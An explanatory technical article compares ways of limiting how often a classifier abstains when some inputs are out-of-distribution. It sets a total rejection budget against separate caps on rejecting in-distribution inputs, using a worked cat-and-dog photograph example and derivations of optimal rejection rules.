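# Learning to abstain under an overall abstention budget, compared with separate limits on rejecting familiar and unfamiliar inputs

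## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain, and what is an abstention budget?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers can also return no class and leave the input to someone else. Researchers call this either abstaining or rejecting the input. An abstention budget is a limit on how often the classifier may abstain. Without such a limit, or a penalty for each rejection, a classifier could avoid all mistakes by rejecting every input.

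The limit is simple to state when all inputs resemble the training data, but researchers disagree about how to define it when some do not. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, cap the total fraction of inputs that the classifier rejects, familiar or not. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD: From Heuristics to Theory*, limit the rejection of familiar inputs but not of unfamiliar ones.

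Suppose a company runs a classifier that labels customers' photographs as cat or dog. Ten thousand photographs arrive each day, and those the classifier abstains on, or rejects, go to a human reviewer who can look at 500 a day. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derives an abstention budget from this kind of limit. If inputs arrive at rate c and people process them at a slower rate m, the classifier may abstain on at most a fraction m/c of them. Here that is 500/10,000, or 5 percent.

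### Two reasons to reject

A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs may not be able to tell which animal is in a photograph of a small fluffy dog taken from behind in poor light, even though it has seen many similar pictures. It cannot label a photograph of a car correctly, because neither answer is right. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining in cases like the dog ambiguity rejection, and in cases like the car novelty rejection.

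Ambiguity can arise because the classes overlap in the available features, or because the chosen type of model is too simple to represent the true boundary between them. More training data solves neither problem. The survey lists several causes of novelty: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change over time, and some people construct inputs to mislead the model.

A cat-or-dog classifier tends to give an ambiguous photograph class probabilities near one half, but it may not do so for a photograph of a car. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities summing to one, so the model must divide all its probability between cat and dog whatever the picture shows. Narasimhan and colleagues note that standard classifiers can give high-confidence predictions even on completely arbitrary inputs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for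 Selective Classification* (2024) reports that the methods it compared rejected properly near the boundary between classes, as designed, but had difficulty when the test images came from a different distribution. It suggests combining ambiguity rejection with novelty rejection.

### The terms

Let x be an input and y its correct class. The classifier h gives an answer h(x). The rejector r outputs r(x) = 1 to reject the input and r(x) = 0 to accept the classifier's answer.

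In-distribution (ID) inputs, or inliers, come from the distribution that supplied the training data, P_in. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers, come from some other distribution, P_out. A misclassification is an ID input with h(x) ≠ y. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines OOD inputs as those whose labels lie wholly outside the training labels, so no answer counts as right for them. Its example is a car shown to a classifier of pets.

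A deployed classifier meets a mixture of both:

P_te = π_in P_in + (1 − π_in) P_out

Here π_in is the share of inputs that are ID, and 1 − π_in is the share that are OOD. If 1,000 of the 10,000 daily photographs show neither a cat nor a dog, then π_in = 0.9. The company does not choose this number, and Xia and Bouganis expect practitioners will usually know little about it.

Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the classifier accepts, so it equals one minus the fraction it rejects. An abstention budget of 5 percent is therefore the same requirement as a minimum coverage of 95 percent.

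### Selective classification

Assume for now that every photograph shows a cat or a dog. The task of choosing which ones to reject then has the name selective classification, and Narasimhan and colleagues write it as

minimise P_in(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) over h and r, subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b

The quantity to minimise is the probability that an input is both accepted and wrong. The constraint is the budget b.

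Which photographs to reject depends on each one's error probability e(x), which is one minus the highest class probability. Suppose 9,000 photographs are clear, with an error probability of 0.02, 600 are blurry, with 0.15, and 400 are very hard, with 0.40. If the classifier answers all of them, the company should expect 180 + 90 + 160 = 430 mistakes a day. If the classifier can reject 500, it should reject all 400 very hard photographs and 100 of the blurry ones, which leaves 255 expected mistakes.

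Many authors divide the errors by the number of accepted inputs instead of by all inputs and call the result the selective risk. In the example, the selective risk is 255/9,500, or about 2.7 percent, compared with 2.55 percent under the formula above. Under either definition, the optimal rejection rule uses the whole budget to reject the inputs with the highest error probabilities.

### A price or a cap

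Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) instead assigns a fixed penalty ε to each rejection and a penalty of 1 to each mistake, and aims to minimize the expected total. The best policy then compares two expected penalties for each input separately, e(x) for answering and ε for rejecting, and rejects when e(x) is greater than ε.

If the penalty for each rejection is 0.20, the classifier rejects the 400 very hard photographs, leaving 270 expected mistakes. If the penalty is 0.10, it also rejects every blurry photograph. This reduces expected mistakes to 180 but sends 1,000 photographs to a reviewer who can handle only 500.

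Setting a cost for each abstention suits a company that knows what a review costs relative to a mistake, but often nobody knows this. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that the two costs may even be in different physical units. Pietraszek found in simulations that the costs entered for abstention had a large effect on how many inputs went unclassified. This led him to propose bounded abstention, which fixes the largest fraction of inputs that may be rejected and minimises the cost of errors on the rest. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) recommends a cap when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected inputs, which is the photograph reviewer's situation.

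Pietraszek also described a third arrangement, in which the classifier abstains as rarely as possible while keeping the cost of its errors within a fixed limit. This suits a medical test that must meet a set standard of accuracy.

Franc and colleagues proved that, for ID inputs, all three arrangements lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier rejects inputs whose expected error is above some threshold, accepts those below it, and if necessary randomises among those exactly on it. A cap also implies how much one more rejection is worth. In the example, the threshold under the 5 percent cap is 0.15, the error probability of a blurry photograph, so one more review slot would prevent 0.15 expected mistakes.

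A fixed penalty for each abstention determines the confidence threshold directly. With a cap on the share of abstentions, the operator has to estimate the threshold, which requires knowing how many inputs score above each candidate value. Unlabelled inputs are enough for this. In the usual procedure, which Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) call coverage calibration in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, the operator computes the classifier's confidence on a held-out sample and, for a 5 percent budget, sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of those scores.

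The abstention rate measured on a sample can differ from the true rate. Shekhar and colleagues bound the gap by √(72 log(4m)/m) for m unlabelled inputs, with probability at least 1 − 1/m. For a million inputs the bound is about 3 percentage points, but this is a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary sampling error would be far smaller. The greater danger is that the inputs change. If the very hard photographs rise from 400 to 900 a day, a classifier with a penalty of 0.20 per abstention sends all 900 to the reviewer. A cap keeps the number at 500 only if someone re-estimates the threshold.

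### Out-of-distribution detection

Now let the cars back in. OOD detection is the task of telling them apart from the cats and dogs, and Narasimhan and colleagues give it the form

minimise P_out(r(x) = 0) over r, subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b

The rejector should accept as few OOD inputs as possible while rejecting at most a fraction b of the ID inputs. In practice, a method computes a score from, for example, the network's outputs, internal features or gradients, and filters inputs by comparing the score with a threshold, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes.

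The problem no longer depends on the classifier h. Rejecting a dog that h would have labelled correctly counts the same as rejecting one it would have mislabelled.

Researchers in this field usually report true and false positive rates, but they disagree about which inputs are the positives. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents this mismatch. Franc and colleagues define a false positive as an OOD input that the rejector accepts, while Narasimhan and colleagues define it as an ID input that the rejector rejects.

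The confusion extends to the standard benchmark figure, FPR@95, a name that has been used for two different measurements. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a suite of benchmarks that counts ID inputs as positive, it is the fraction of OOD inputs accepted when 95 percent of ID inputs are accepted. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports the fraction of ID inputs rejected when 95 percent of OOD inputs are rejected, which it calls FNR@95, and notes that a 2019 paper calls the same quantity FPR@95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95 percent of the ID data is classified correctly. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5 percent, so the intended figure is presumably the fraction of OOD inputs accepted.

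A good rejector has a low ID rejection rate, which is the fraction of ID inputs it rejects, and a low OOD acceptance rate, which is the fraction of OOD inputs it accepts.

| Plain name | Formula | If ID is positive | If OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID rejection rate | P_in(r(x) = 1) | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| ID acceptance rate | P_in(r(x) = 0) | true positive rate | true negative rate |
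| OOD acceptance rate | P_out(r(x) = 0) | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| OOD rejection rate | P_out(r(x) = 1) | true negative rate | true positive rate |

### A fraction of what?

The company wants to keep both cars and hopelessly blurred dogs away from the classifier. Xia and Bouganis named this joint task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD). Unlike OOD detection, SCOD groups misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs and separates both from correctly classified ID inputs.

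A better OOD detector can therefore be a worse tool for the company. Xia and Bouganis compared two scores on a network trained on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD inputs. One score was the highest softmax probability. The other, Energy, is computed from the network's raw outputs before the softmax. Energy separated ID from OOD inputs better because it scored misclassified ID inputs more like correctly classified ones. The separation between OOD inputs and correctly classified ID inputs hardly changed, so Energy was the worse score for SCOD. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* still describes testing on both kinds of input together as under-explored.

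SCOD also makes the budget ambiguous. The two older problems have the same constraint, P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b, but it does a different job in each. In selective classification all inputs are ID, so the constraint limits everything that goes to the reviewer. In OOD detection it limits only the ID inputs among them. The overall rejection rate in deployment is

P_te(r(x) = 1) = π_in P_in(r(x) = 1) + (1 − π_in) P_out(r(x) = 1)

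When π_in = 1, the second term vanishes and the overall rate equals the ID rejection rate. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, make the same observation in terms of acceptance. Without OOD inputs, the ID acceptance rate is the coverage, and their model becomes ordinary bounded abstention. A limit stated only as "at most 5 percent" then naturally refers to the overall rejection rate, though an author can still choose to split the limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), for example, uses two constraints on reject rates where Pietraszek uses a single overall one.

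When some inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), an abstention budget can be defined in two ways. Narasimhan and colleagues limit the rejection rate over the whole test distribution, P_te, so the budget covers rejections of both in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues (2024) instead set a minimum acceptance rate for ID inputs. They see an advantage in this limit not depending on the share of OOD inputs, which is usually unknown and often changes.

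The readings have very different results for the company. Take the day when 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs show neither a cat nor a dog. If 5 percent means 5 percent of all photographs, the classifier may reject 500. Even if it uses every rejection on an OOD photograph, it still labels the other 500 OOD photographs as cats or dogs, and no ambiguous photograph of a cat or dog reaches the reviewer. If 5 percent means 5 percent of the ID photographs, the classifier may reject 450 of those and as many OOD photographs as it can detect. If it detects 900, the reviewer receives 1,350 photographs but has time for only 500.

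## How does one cap on all rejections differ from separate limits?

Under either a total budget or a limit on ID rejections, which photographs go to the reviewer also depends on what the classifier is designed to minimise. Researchers have paired these limits with several different goals.

### A day with four kinds of photograph

We can compare the formulations using a quiet day of 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show a cat or a dog and 100 show something else, so π_in is 0.9. Suppose the rejector can sort the photographs into four groups but cannot tell apart those within a group.

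| Group | What the photographs show | ID | ID errors | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear pictures of cats and dogs | 700 | 7 | 0 |
| B | Blurry pictures of cats and dogs | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| C | Small furry animals far from the camera | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| D | Cars and buildings | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The "ID errors" column gives the number of cats and dogs that the classifier would mislabel. Group C mixes cats and dogs with foxes and rabbits. The rejector cannot remove the 40 foxes and rabbits without also removing the 50 cats and dogs.

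The classifier makes a wrong acceptance when it mislabels a cat or dog or gives any label to an OOD photograph. If it labels every photograph, it makes 77 + 100 = 177 wrong acceptances. The company counts them equally.

### Both kinds of limit on one plot

The overall rejection rate is the average of the ID and OOD rejection rates, weighted by π_in and 1 − π_in, so a plot of those two rates can show both kinds of limit. The plot is a square with the ID rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the OOD rejection rate on the vertical axis, each from 0 to 100 percent. A rejector that accepts everything is in the bottom left corner. A perfect OOD detector is in the top left, because it rejects every outlier and no inlier.

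A 5 percent cap on ID rejection is a vertical line at 5 percent. The company may use any rejector on the line or to its left, at any height.

A 15 percent budget is a sloping line on the plot. It meets the bottom edge at an ID rejection rate of 16.7 percent, where all 150 rejections are cats and dogs, and the top edge at 5.6 percent, where the classifier rejects all 100 OOD photographs, leaving 50 rejections for cats and dogs. The slope is −π_in/(1 − π_in), which is −9 here because nine photographs are one percentage point of the ID rejection rate but nine percentage points of the OOD rejection rate.

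Under the 5 percent ID cap, the reviewer may have to check up to 145 photographs, including 45 cats and dogs and all 100 outliers. The 15 percent budget limits the reviewer's workload to 150 photographs, but up to 16.7 percent of the cats and dogs could go without a label.

The plot does not show how many mistakes remain. Suppose two rejectors both reject group D and 45 cats and dogs, but one takes the 45 from group A and the other takes them from group B. Both are at the same point on the plot, yet rejecting the 45 from group A prevents less than one expected mistake, while rejecting the 45 from group B prevents 18.

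### A cap on the total

Narasimhan and colleagues combine the goals of selective classification and OOD detection under one budget:

minimise (1 − c_fn) P_in(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + c_fn P_out(r(x) = 0) over h and r, subject to P_te(r(x) = 1) ≤ b

The first term is the rate of accepted errors among ID inputs, and the second is the OOD acceptance rate. The user chooses the outlier cost c_fn, between 0 and 1, to weight the second term relative to the first.

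The choice of c_fn has to account for the two rates' different denominators. One mislabelled dog adds 1/900 to the first rate, while one accepted car adds 1/100 to the second. To count the two errors equally, the company must set c_fn to 0.1, the OOD share. Setting it to 0.5 would weight the two rates equally, but one accepted car would then count as much as nine mislabelled dogs.

With c_fn at 0.1, the best use of the budget is to reject the groups in which the largest fraction of answers would be wrong. That fraction is 60/60 in group D, 50/90 in group C, 60/150 in group B and 7/700 in group A. A 15 percent budget therefore covers exactly groups D and C, which gives an ID rejection rate of 5.6 percent and leaves 67 wrong acceptances, all mislabelled cats and dogs. A 30 percent budget also covers group B, which raises the ID rejection rate to 22.2 percent and leaves 7 wrong acceptances.

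A total budget does not determine how the rejections divide between ID and OOD inputs, so even an obvious outlier may be accepted if blurry dogs fill the reviewer's queue. If the company set c_fn below about 0.04, the same 15 percent would go entirely to group B. The classifier would then label every car and every fox as a cat or a dog, and the result would sit at the bottom end of the sloping line.

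This competition disappears when only ID rejections count. The difference is easiest to see in a model from Franc and colleagues' 2023 paper, which uses penalties instead of caps. Besides the loss for a wrong label, the model has a penalty ε₁ for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for answering an OOD input, and ε₃ for correctly rejecting an OOD input. A total budget in effect sets ε₃ equal to ε₁, since a car and a dog each use one rejection, while an ID cap in effect sets ε₃ to zero. A total budget suits a company whose reviewer spends as long on a car as on a dog. An ID cap would suit a service that returns no label instead of sending the input to a reviewer, because the owner of the car photograph loses nothing.

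### A limit on ID inputs alone

Suppose the company adopts the standard OOD detection problem, with a 5 percent cap on ID rejection and the only goal being to accept as few OOD inputs as possible. The classifier can then reject up to 45 cats and dogs. Rejecting group D doesn't count toward this limit, so the classifier can also reject 90 percent of group C, which uses all 45 rejections and removes 36 more OOD photographs.

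The reviewer receives 141 photographs, and 72 wrong acceptances remain, of which 4 are OOD photographs and 68 are mislabelled cats and dogs. This is close to the result of the 15 percent budget, and a total budget of 14.1 percent would lead to exactly the same rejections on this day. If the company knows the mixture of inputs and the mixture stays the same, it can often translate one kind of limit into the other, but the translation fails when the number of OOD photographs changes.

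It can also fail when the limit is looser. If the company raises the ID cap from 5 to 22.2 percent, the classifier can reject all of group C, and no OOD photographs remain. It can then reject another 150 cats and dogs, but the goal does not include mislabelled cats and dogs, so rejecting the blurry ones in group B scores the same as rejecting 150 photographs from group A or rejecting nothing more. Under the 30 percent budget, whose goal does include those mistakes, the classifier rejected group B and prevented 60 of them.

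The fault lies in the goal rather than in the cap. Franc and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, keep a limit on ID inputs but also penalise ID errors:

minimise (1 − c_fn) P_in(h(x) ≠ y given r(x) = 0) + c_fn P_out(r(x) = 0) over h and r, subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ κ

They write the constraint as a minimum ID acceptance rate, which here equals 1 − κ. They also let the rejector reject an input with some probability. The example needs this because the limit of rejecting 5 percent of the cats and dogs is reached partway through group C.

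With κ at 5 percent and c_fn at 0.1, this formulation again rejects group D and 90 percent of group C. It would use the 45 ID rejections on group B instead only if c_fn were below about 0.03. It would still reject group D in that case, as long as c_fn was above zero, because rejecting cars carries no penalty. With κ at 22.2 percent, it rejects groups B, C and D, as the 30 percent budget does, and leaves the same 7 wrong acceptances.

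The two goals also differ in that Narasimhan and colleagues divide accepted ID errors by all ID inputs, while Franc and colleagues divide them by accepted ID inputs. When the classifier uses its whole ID allowance, this difference has the same effect as a small change in c_fn, because the number of accepted ID inputs is then fixed. The difference is larger when the limit is generous. Suppose the company sets a total budget of 50 percent. After rejecting groups B, C and D, the classifier has 200 rejections left. Under the formula of Narasimhan and colleagues, it uses them all on clear photographs from group A, to prevent two expected mistakes. If the errors are divided by accepted ID inputs, these rejections don't help, because the error rate in group A stays at 1 percent however many of its photographs the classifier rejects.

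In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues keep their goal but replace the minimum ID acceptance rate with a minimum total coverage. They call both versions well defined. They write that the choice depends on whether an application needs to accept a set portion of the ID inputs or of all inputs, but they see several practical advantages in the ID limit.

Xia and Bouganis's version of the SCOD task has neither kind of cap. The classifier accepts an input when a confidence score reaches a threshold t, and the aim is to minimise the average loss over accepted inputs for a given t. An accepted ID input that is misclassified has a loss of β, and an accepted OOD input has a loss of 1 − β. These losses apply per input, so setting β = 0.5 weights every wrong acceptance equally, whatever the OOD share.

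Later papers describe this problem as though it limited ID rejections. Narasimhan and colleagues say that it constrains "the ID recall", and Franc and colleagues present their 2024 definition as a slight generalisation of the problem. The formal statement, however, fixes only t. This does not by itself guarantee any particular ID acceptance rate, because the number of cats and dogs below a given threshold depends on the score the company uses.

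### Two limits at once

Some formulations limit two quantities and minimise a third. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, add a limit on classification errors to the OOD detection problem:

minimise P_out(r(x) = 0) over h and r, subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ κ and P_in(h(x) ≠ y) ≤ τ

The limit τ applies to the classifier's errors on all ID inputs, including those it would reject, so rejecting a blurry photo of a dog does not help meet the limit. The limit is meant to stop the classifier from losing accuracy while it learns to detect outliers, since one neural network does both tasks.

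Narasimhan and colleagues restate this problem with the second constraint as P_in(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) ≤ τ, which counts only errors on accepted inputs. The company can then lower the error rate by rejecting blurry photographs, whereas under the original constraint it could do so only by improving the classifier.

The bounded TPR-FPR model, from the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues, instead limits both per-distribution rates and minimises errors:

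minimise P_in(h(x) ≠ y given r(x) = 0) over h and r, subject to P_in(r(x) = 0) ≥ φ_min and P_out(r(x) = 0) ≤ ρ_max

Here, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs accepted, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs accepted. With FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, the minimum TPR is a horizontal line and the maximum FPR is a vertical one. The allowed rejectors lie in the rectangle at the top left.

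Suppose the company requires the classifier to accept at least 95 percent of cats and dogs and at most 20 percent of OOD photographs. The classifier rejects group D and half of group C, which leaves exactly 20 OOD photographs and uses 25 of the 45 allowed ID rejections. It uses the other 20 on group B, where mistakes are most common. It then accepts 64 cats and dogs that it mislabels and 20 OOD photographs, for 84 wrong acceptances. It could have rejected 16 more OOD photographs, as the detector with only an ID cap did, but it gains nothing by rejecting more once it meets the 20 percent limit.

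The same paper has a second version, the bounded precision-recall model, which sets a minimum precision instead of a limit on OOD acceptance. Precision here is the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the ID acceptance rate. For example, a company might require that at least 98 percent of the photographs it labels show a cat or a dog. If it accepts 855 photographs of cats and dogs, it can accept at most 17 OOD photographs.

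Precision, like a total rejection budget, depends on how many OOD photographs arrive. The paper suggests using the precision-based model when the OOD share is known and the TPR-FPR model when it is not. On the plot, a minimum precision is a line through the top right corner, and its slope changes with the OOD share.

| Formulation | What it minimises | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
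| Narasimhan and colleagues | Weighted sum of accepted ID errors and accepted OOD inputs | Overall rejection rate | How rejections divide between ID and OOD |
| Franc and colleagues, 2024 | Weighted sum of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the OOD acceptance rate | ID rejection rate | OOD and overall rejection rates |
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | OOD acceptance rate | ID rejection rate; classifier's error rate on all ID inputs | Overall rejection rate; which ID errors to reject |
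| Franc and colleagues, 2023, TPR-FPR | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | ID rejection rate; OOD acceptance rate | Overall rejection rate |
| Franc and colleagues, 2023, precision-recall | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | ID rejection rate; OOD share of accepted inputs | Overall rejection rate |
| Xia and Bouganis | Average loss on accepted inputs | Nothing, for a given score threshold | All rejection rates |

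The papers use the letter α for three different things. It is the ID share in Xia and Bouganis, the cap on ID rejection in Katz-Samuels and colleagues, and the outlier cost in Franc and colleagues (2024).

### Limits that cannot both hold

With two limits, the company can set targets that are impossible to meet together. For example, it might want to reject at most 5 percent of cats and dogs and mislabel at most 5 percent of them.

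The request cannot be met under the constraint that Katz-Samuels and colleagues wrote, because the classifier mislabels 77 of the 900 cats and dogs, or 8.6 percent, and no choice of rejections changes that figure. The company would need a more accurate classifier.

Counting only mistakes on accepted inputs lowers the error rate, but not to the 5 percent limit. That limit allows 45 mistakes, so the classifier must avoid 32 of its 77. It may reject 45 cats and dogs. Even if all 45 come from group B, where 40 percent of the labels are wrong, it avoids only 18 mistakes. That leaves 59 mistakes, or 6.6 percent.

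To keep the accepted error rate at 5 percent, the company must allow the classifier to reject at least 80 cats and dogs, or 8.9 percent. If it sets the cap at exactly that level, all 80 must come from group B. The classifier can still reject group D, but it has to accept all of group C, including the 40 foxes and rabbits. The reviewer receives 140 photographs, and 85 wrong acceptances remain. A total budget of 14 percent sends the reviewer the same number of photographs and leaves about 73 wrong acceptances. The company may still need the two limits if it has promised customers that no more than 5 percent of their pets will receive the wrong label, but keeping that promise means accepting more outliers.

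Limits on the two rejection rates can also conflict. If the classifier may reject only 5 percent of cats and dogs, it cannot bring the OOD acceptance rate below 4 percent, because the last 4 OOD photographs are in group C. It therefore could not meet a 2 percent limit on OOD acceptance.

Franc and colleagues report a case of this kind in their 2023 paper. They tested four example methods on synthetic data, requiring each to accept at least 70 percent of ID inputs and at most 20 percent of OOD inputs. Three met both limits, with error rates on accepted ID inputs between 13.3 and 15.7 percent. The fourth, which was the worst at separating ID from OOD inputs, could not. It also could not accept 70 percent of ID inputs with 90 percent precision. So whether two limits are compatible depends on the method as well as the data, and the company may not find out until it has trained and tested a classifier.

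One way to avoid the problem is to base a limit on what an existing classifier already achieves. In their experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues capped ID rejection at 5 percent but set τ at twice the loss of the network they started from, so training began with the accuracy limit already satisfied. This is safe for training, but τ is then not a standard of accuracy that the company chose for its own reasons.

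A total budget can always be met, because a classifier that rejects nothing satisfies it. The same is true of a cap on ID rejection alone, so the total budget has no advantage in this respect over the 2024 formulation of Franc and colleagues. Limits conflict only when one restricts rejections and another requires them.

But a limit that the company can always meet doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. With a 5 percent budget on the example day, the classifier does best by rejecting 50 of the 60 photographs in group D, and it still makes 127 wrong acceptances.

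## Which inputs should be rejected when all rejections share one budget?

In the four-group example, the company made the best use of its budget by first rejecting the groups with the largest fraction of wrong answers. That ranking worked because the company counted every wrong acceptance equally. A rule for any outlier cost needs two numbers for each input. One is the error probability e(x), and the other is the density ratio

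g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x)

where p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of the ID and OOD distributions at x. If photographs like x are six times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, g(x) is 6. For a photograph that could never come from the ID distribution, g(x) is infinite.

A real company has to estimate both numbers. Statisticians call the rule that uses the exact values Bayes-optimal, because no other rule can do better on average.

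### From a cap to a price

Narasimhan and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of accepted ID errors and accepted OOD inputs, while keeping the overall rejection rate at or below b. The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the cap with a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of budget. The rejector then minimises

(1 − c_fn) P_in(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + c_fn P_out(r(x) = 0) + λ P_te(r(x) = 1)

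If rejections carry no penalty, the best rejector rejects every input with any risk of a mistake. It rejects fewer as the penalty per rejection rises. If it uses exactly the budget b at some penalty, it also solves the problem with the cap. Any other rejector within the budget would incur no more in rejection penalties, so if it also had a lower weighted error, its total of error and penalties would be lower. The first rejector would then not be the best at that penalty, which is a contradiction.

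The classifier's answers affect only the first term, so the classifier should always give the most probable class, whichever inputs the rejector rejects. Its chance of a mistake on an ID input x is then e(x).

The rejector can now compare two costs for each input separately:

- Accepting x costs (1 − c_fn) e(x) p_in(x) + c_fn p_out(x).
- Rejecting x costs λ[π_in p_in(x) + (1 − π_in) p_out(x)].

It should reject x when accepting costs more. Dividing both costs by p_in(x) and collecting the terms in g(x) on the left gives the rule:

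reject x when (1 − c_fn) e(x) + [c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)] g(x) > λ π_in

The penalty λ appears twice. On the right, it applies to rejecting an ID input. In the square brackets, it reduces the benefit of rejecting an OOD input, because that rejection also uses budget.

Narasimhan and colleagues write c_in for λ π_in and c_out for the expression in square brackets. The published paper swaps these two definitions in an appendix on experimental settings.

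Suppose one input in ten is OOD, c_fn is 0.1 and the penalty per rejection is 0.4. The rule then rejects x when e(x) is greater than 0.4 − 0.067 g(x), so the confidence threshold varies from one input to the next. It rejects a photograph with g(x) = 0 only if the error probability is above 0.4, and one with g(x) = 3 if it is above 0.2. It rejects any photograph with g(x) above 6, however confident the classifier is.

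### Ranking inputs by the harm avoided

Dividing the cost of accepting an input by the budget needed to reject it gives the same rule as a ranking:

v(x) = [(1 − c_fn) e(x) + c_fn g(x)] / [π_in + (1 − π_in) g(x)]

The quantity v(x) is the harm avoided per unit of budget. The rejector rejects inputs in descending order of v(x) until the budget runs out, and the threshold λ is the value of v(x) at that point. The order does not depend on the budget b, so an input rejected under a small budget is also rejected under a larger one.

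The formula is easier to read in terms of q(x), the probability that a deployed input x is OOD:

v(x) = [1 − q(x)] e(x) (1 − c_fn)/π_in + q(x) c_fn/(1 − π_in)

An input that is certainly ID has a value of e(x)(1 − c_fn)/π_in, and one that is certainly an outlier has a value of c_fn/(1 − π_in). The value of every other input falls between these two in proportion to q(x).

### What the outlier cost means

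Dividing the value of a certain outlier by the value of a certain ID error, where e(x) = 1, shows how many such errors one outlier is worth:

[c_fn/(1 − c_fn)] × [π_in/(1 − π_in)]

| Outlier cost c_fn | OOD share | Certain ID errors that equal one certain outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 27 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.11 |

The relative weight of the two kinds of mistake depends on the mixture because c_fn weights two rates with different denominators. As in the four-group example, the two kinds count equally only when c_fn equals the OOD share.

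If the exchange rate is above 1, the classifier rejects an input that is certainly OOD before any ID input, since e(x) cannot exceed 1. If the rate is below 1, it rejects some ID inputs first. With c_fn at 0.1 and half the inputs OOD, it rejects an ID input with an error probability above 0.11 before an obvious car. For example, it would reject a dog that it has an 80 percent chance of labelling correctly before it rejected the car.

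If there are enough such dogs to use the whole budget, the minimum benefit that justifies a rejection rises to 0.36, while rejecting an input that is certainly an outlier is worth only 0.2. The expression in square brackets in the rule is then negative, so looking more like an outlier makes an input less likely to be rejected. Narasimhan and colleagues state that the best rejector rejects every input with zero ID density. Their proof assumes that c_out is not negative, but a tight budget combined with a low penalty for accepting outliers can make it negative.

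They describe c_fn as how averse the user is to predicting on OOD inputs, with a value near 1 meaning almost no tolerance. Their main experiments set it to 0.75 with half the test inputs OOD, so accepting one outlier counts as much as three ID errors. The formula they use to score those experiments adds up individual mistakes instead of rates. It would keep the same three-to-one weighting for any mixture, so it matches the original goal only when half the inputs are OOD.

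When c_fn equals the OOD share, v(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer to x is wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats rejection as a statistical test of whether the answer is right or wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this test is the density of x among correctly answered inputs divided by its density among wrongly answered ones. This score falls as the probability of a wrong answer rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as v(x). Because it pools ID and OOD inputs, it doesn't need c_fn, but the user can't weight the two kinds of mistake differently.

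### The rule under a limit on ID rejections

Franc and colleagues (2024) limit the ID rejection rate to κ but do not limit OOD rejections. They minimise the ratio of accepted ID errors to accepted ID inputs. Ratios are harder to minimise, but they remove this difficulty with a short argument.

If a rejector accepts more than the required fraction 1 − κ of ID inputs, we can scale down all its acceptance probabilities by the same factor until it accepts exactly that fraction. This leaves the error rate among accepted ID inputs unchanged and cannot raise the OOD acceptance rate. So there is always an optimal rejector that accepts exactly 1 − κ of ID inputs, and the denominator of its error rate is the constant 1 − κ.

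Accepting x then adds (1 − c_fn) e(x) p_in(x)/(1 − κ) + c_fn p_out(x) to the quantity they minimise. Rejecting x uses only p_in(x) of the ID allowance. Dividing the first by the second gives the harm avoided per ID rejection:

(1 − c_fn) e(x)/(1 − κ) + c_fn g(x)

Multiplying by the constant (1 − κ)/(1 − c_fn) does not change the order, and gives the score

s(x) = e(x) + β g(x), where β = c_fn(1 − κ)/(1 − c_fn)

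Franc and colleagues write this as β = α tpr_min/(1 − α), where α is the outlier cost and tpr_min is the minimum ID acceptance rate. If the outlier cost is 0.1 and the company may reject 5 percent of cats and dogs, β is about 0.106. The company can calculate β without knowing the OOD share. It then only has to find the threshold that rejects 5 percent of ID inputs.

Both limits therefore lead to a rule of the same form, which rejects x when e(x) plus some multiple of g(x) exceeds a threshold.

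| Limit | Multiple of g(x) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | [c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)]/(1 − c_fn) | λ π_in/(1 − c_fn) |
| ID rejection rate | c_fn(1 − κ)/(1 − c_fn) | The value at which the classifier rejects a fraction κ of ID inputs |

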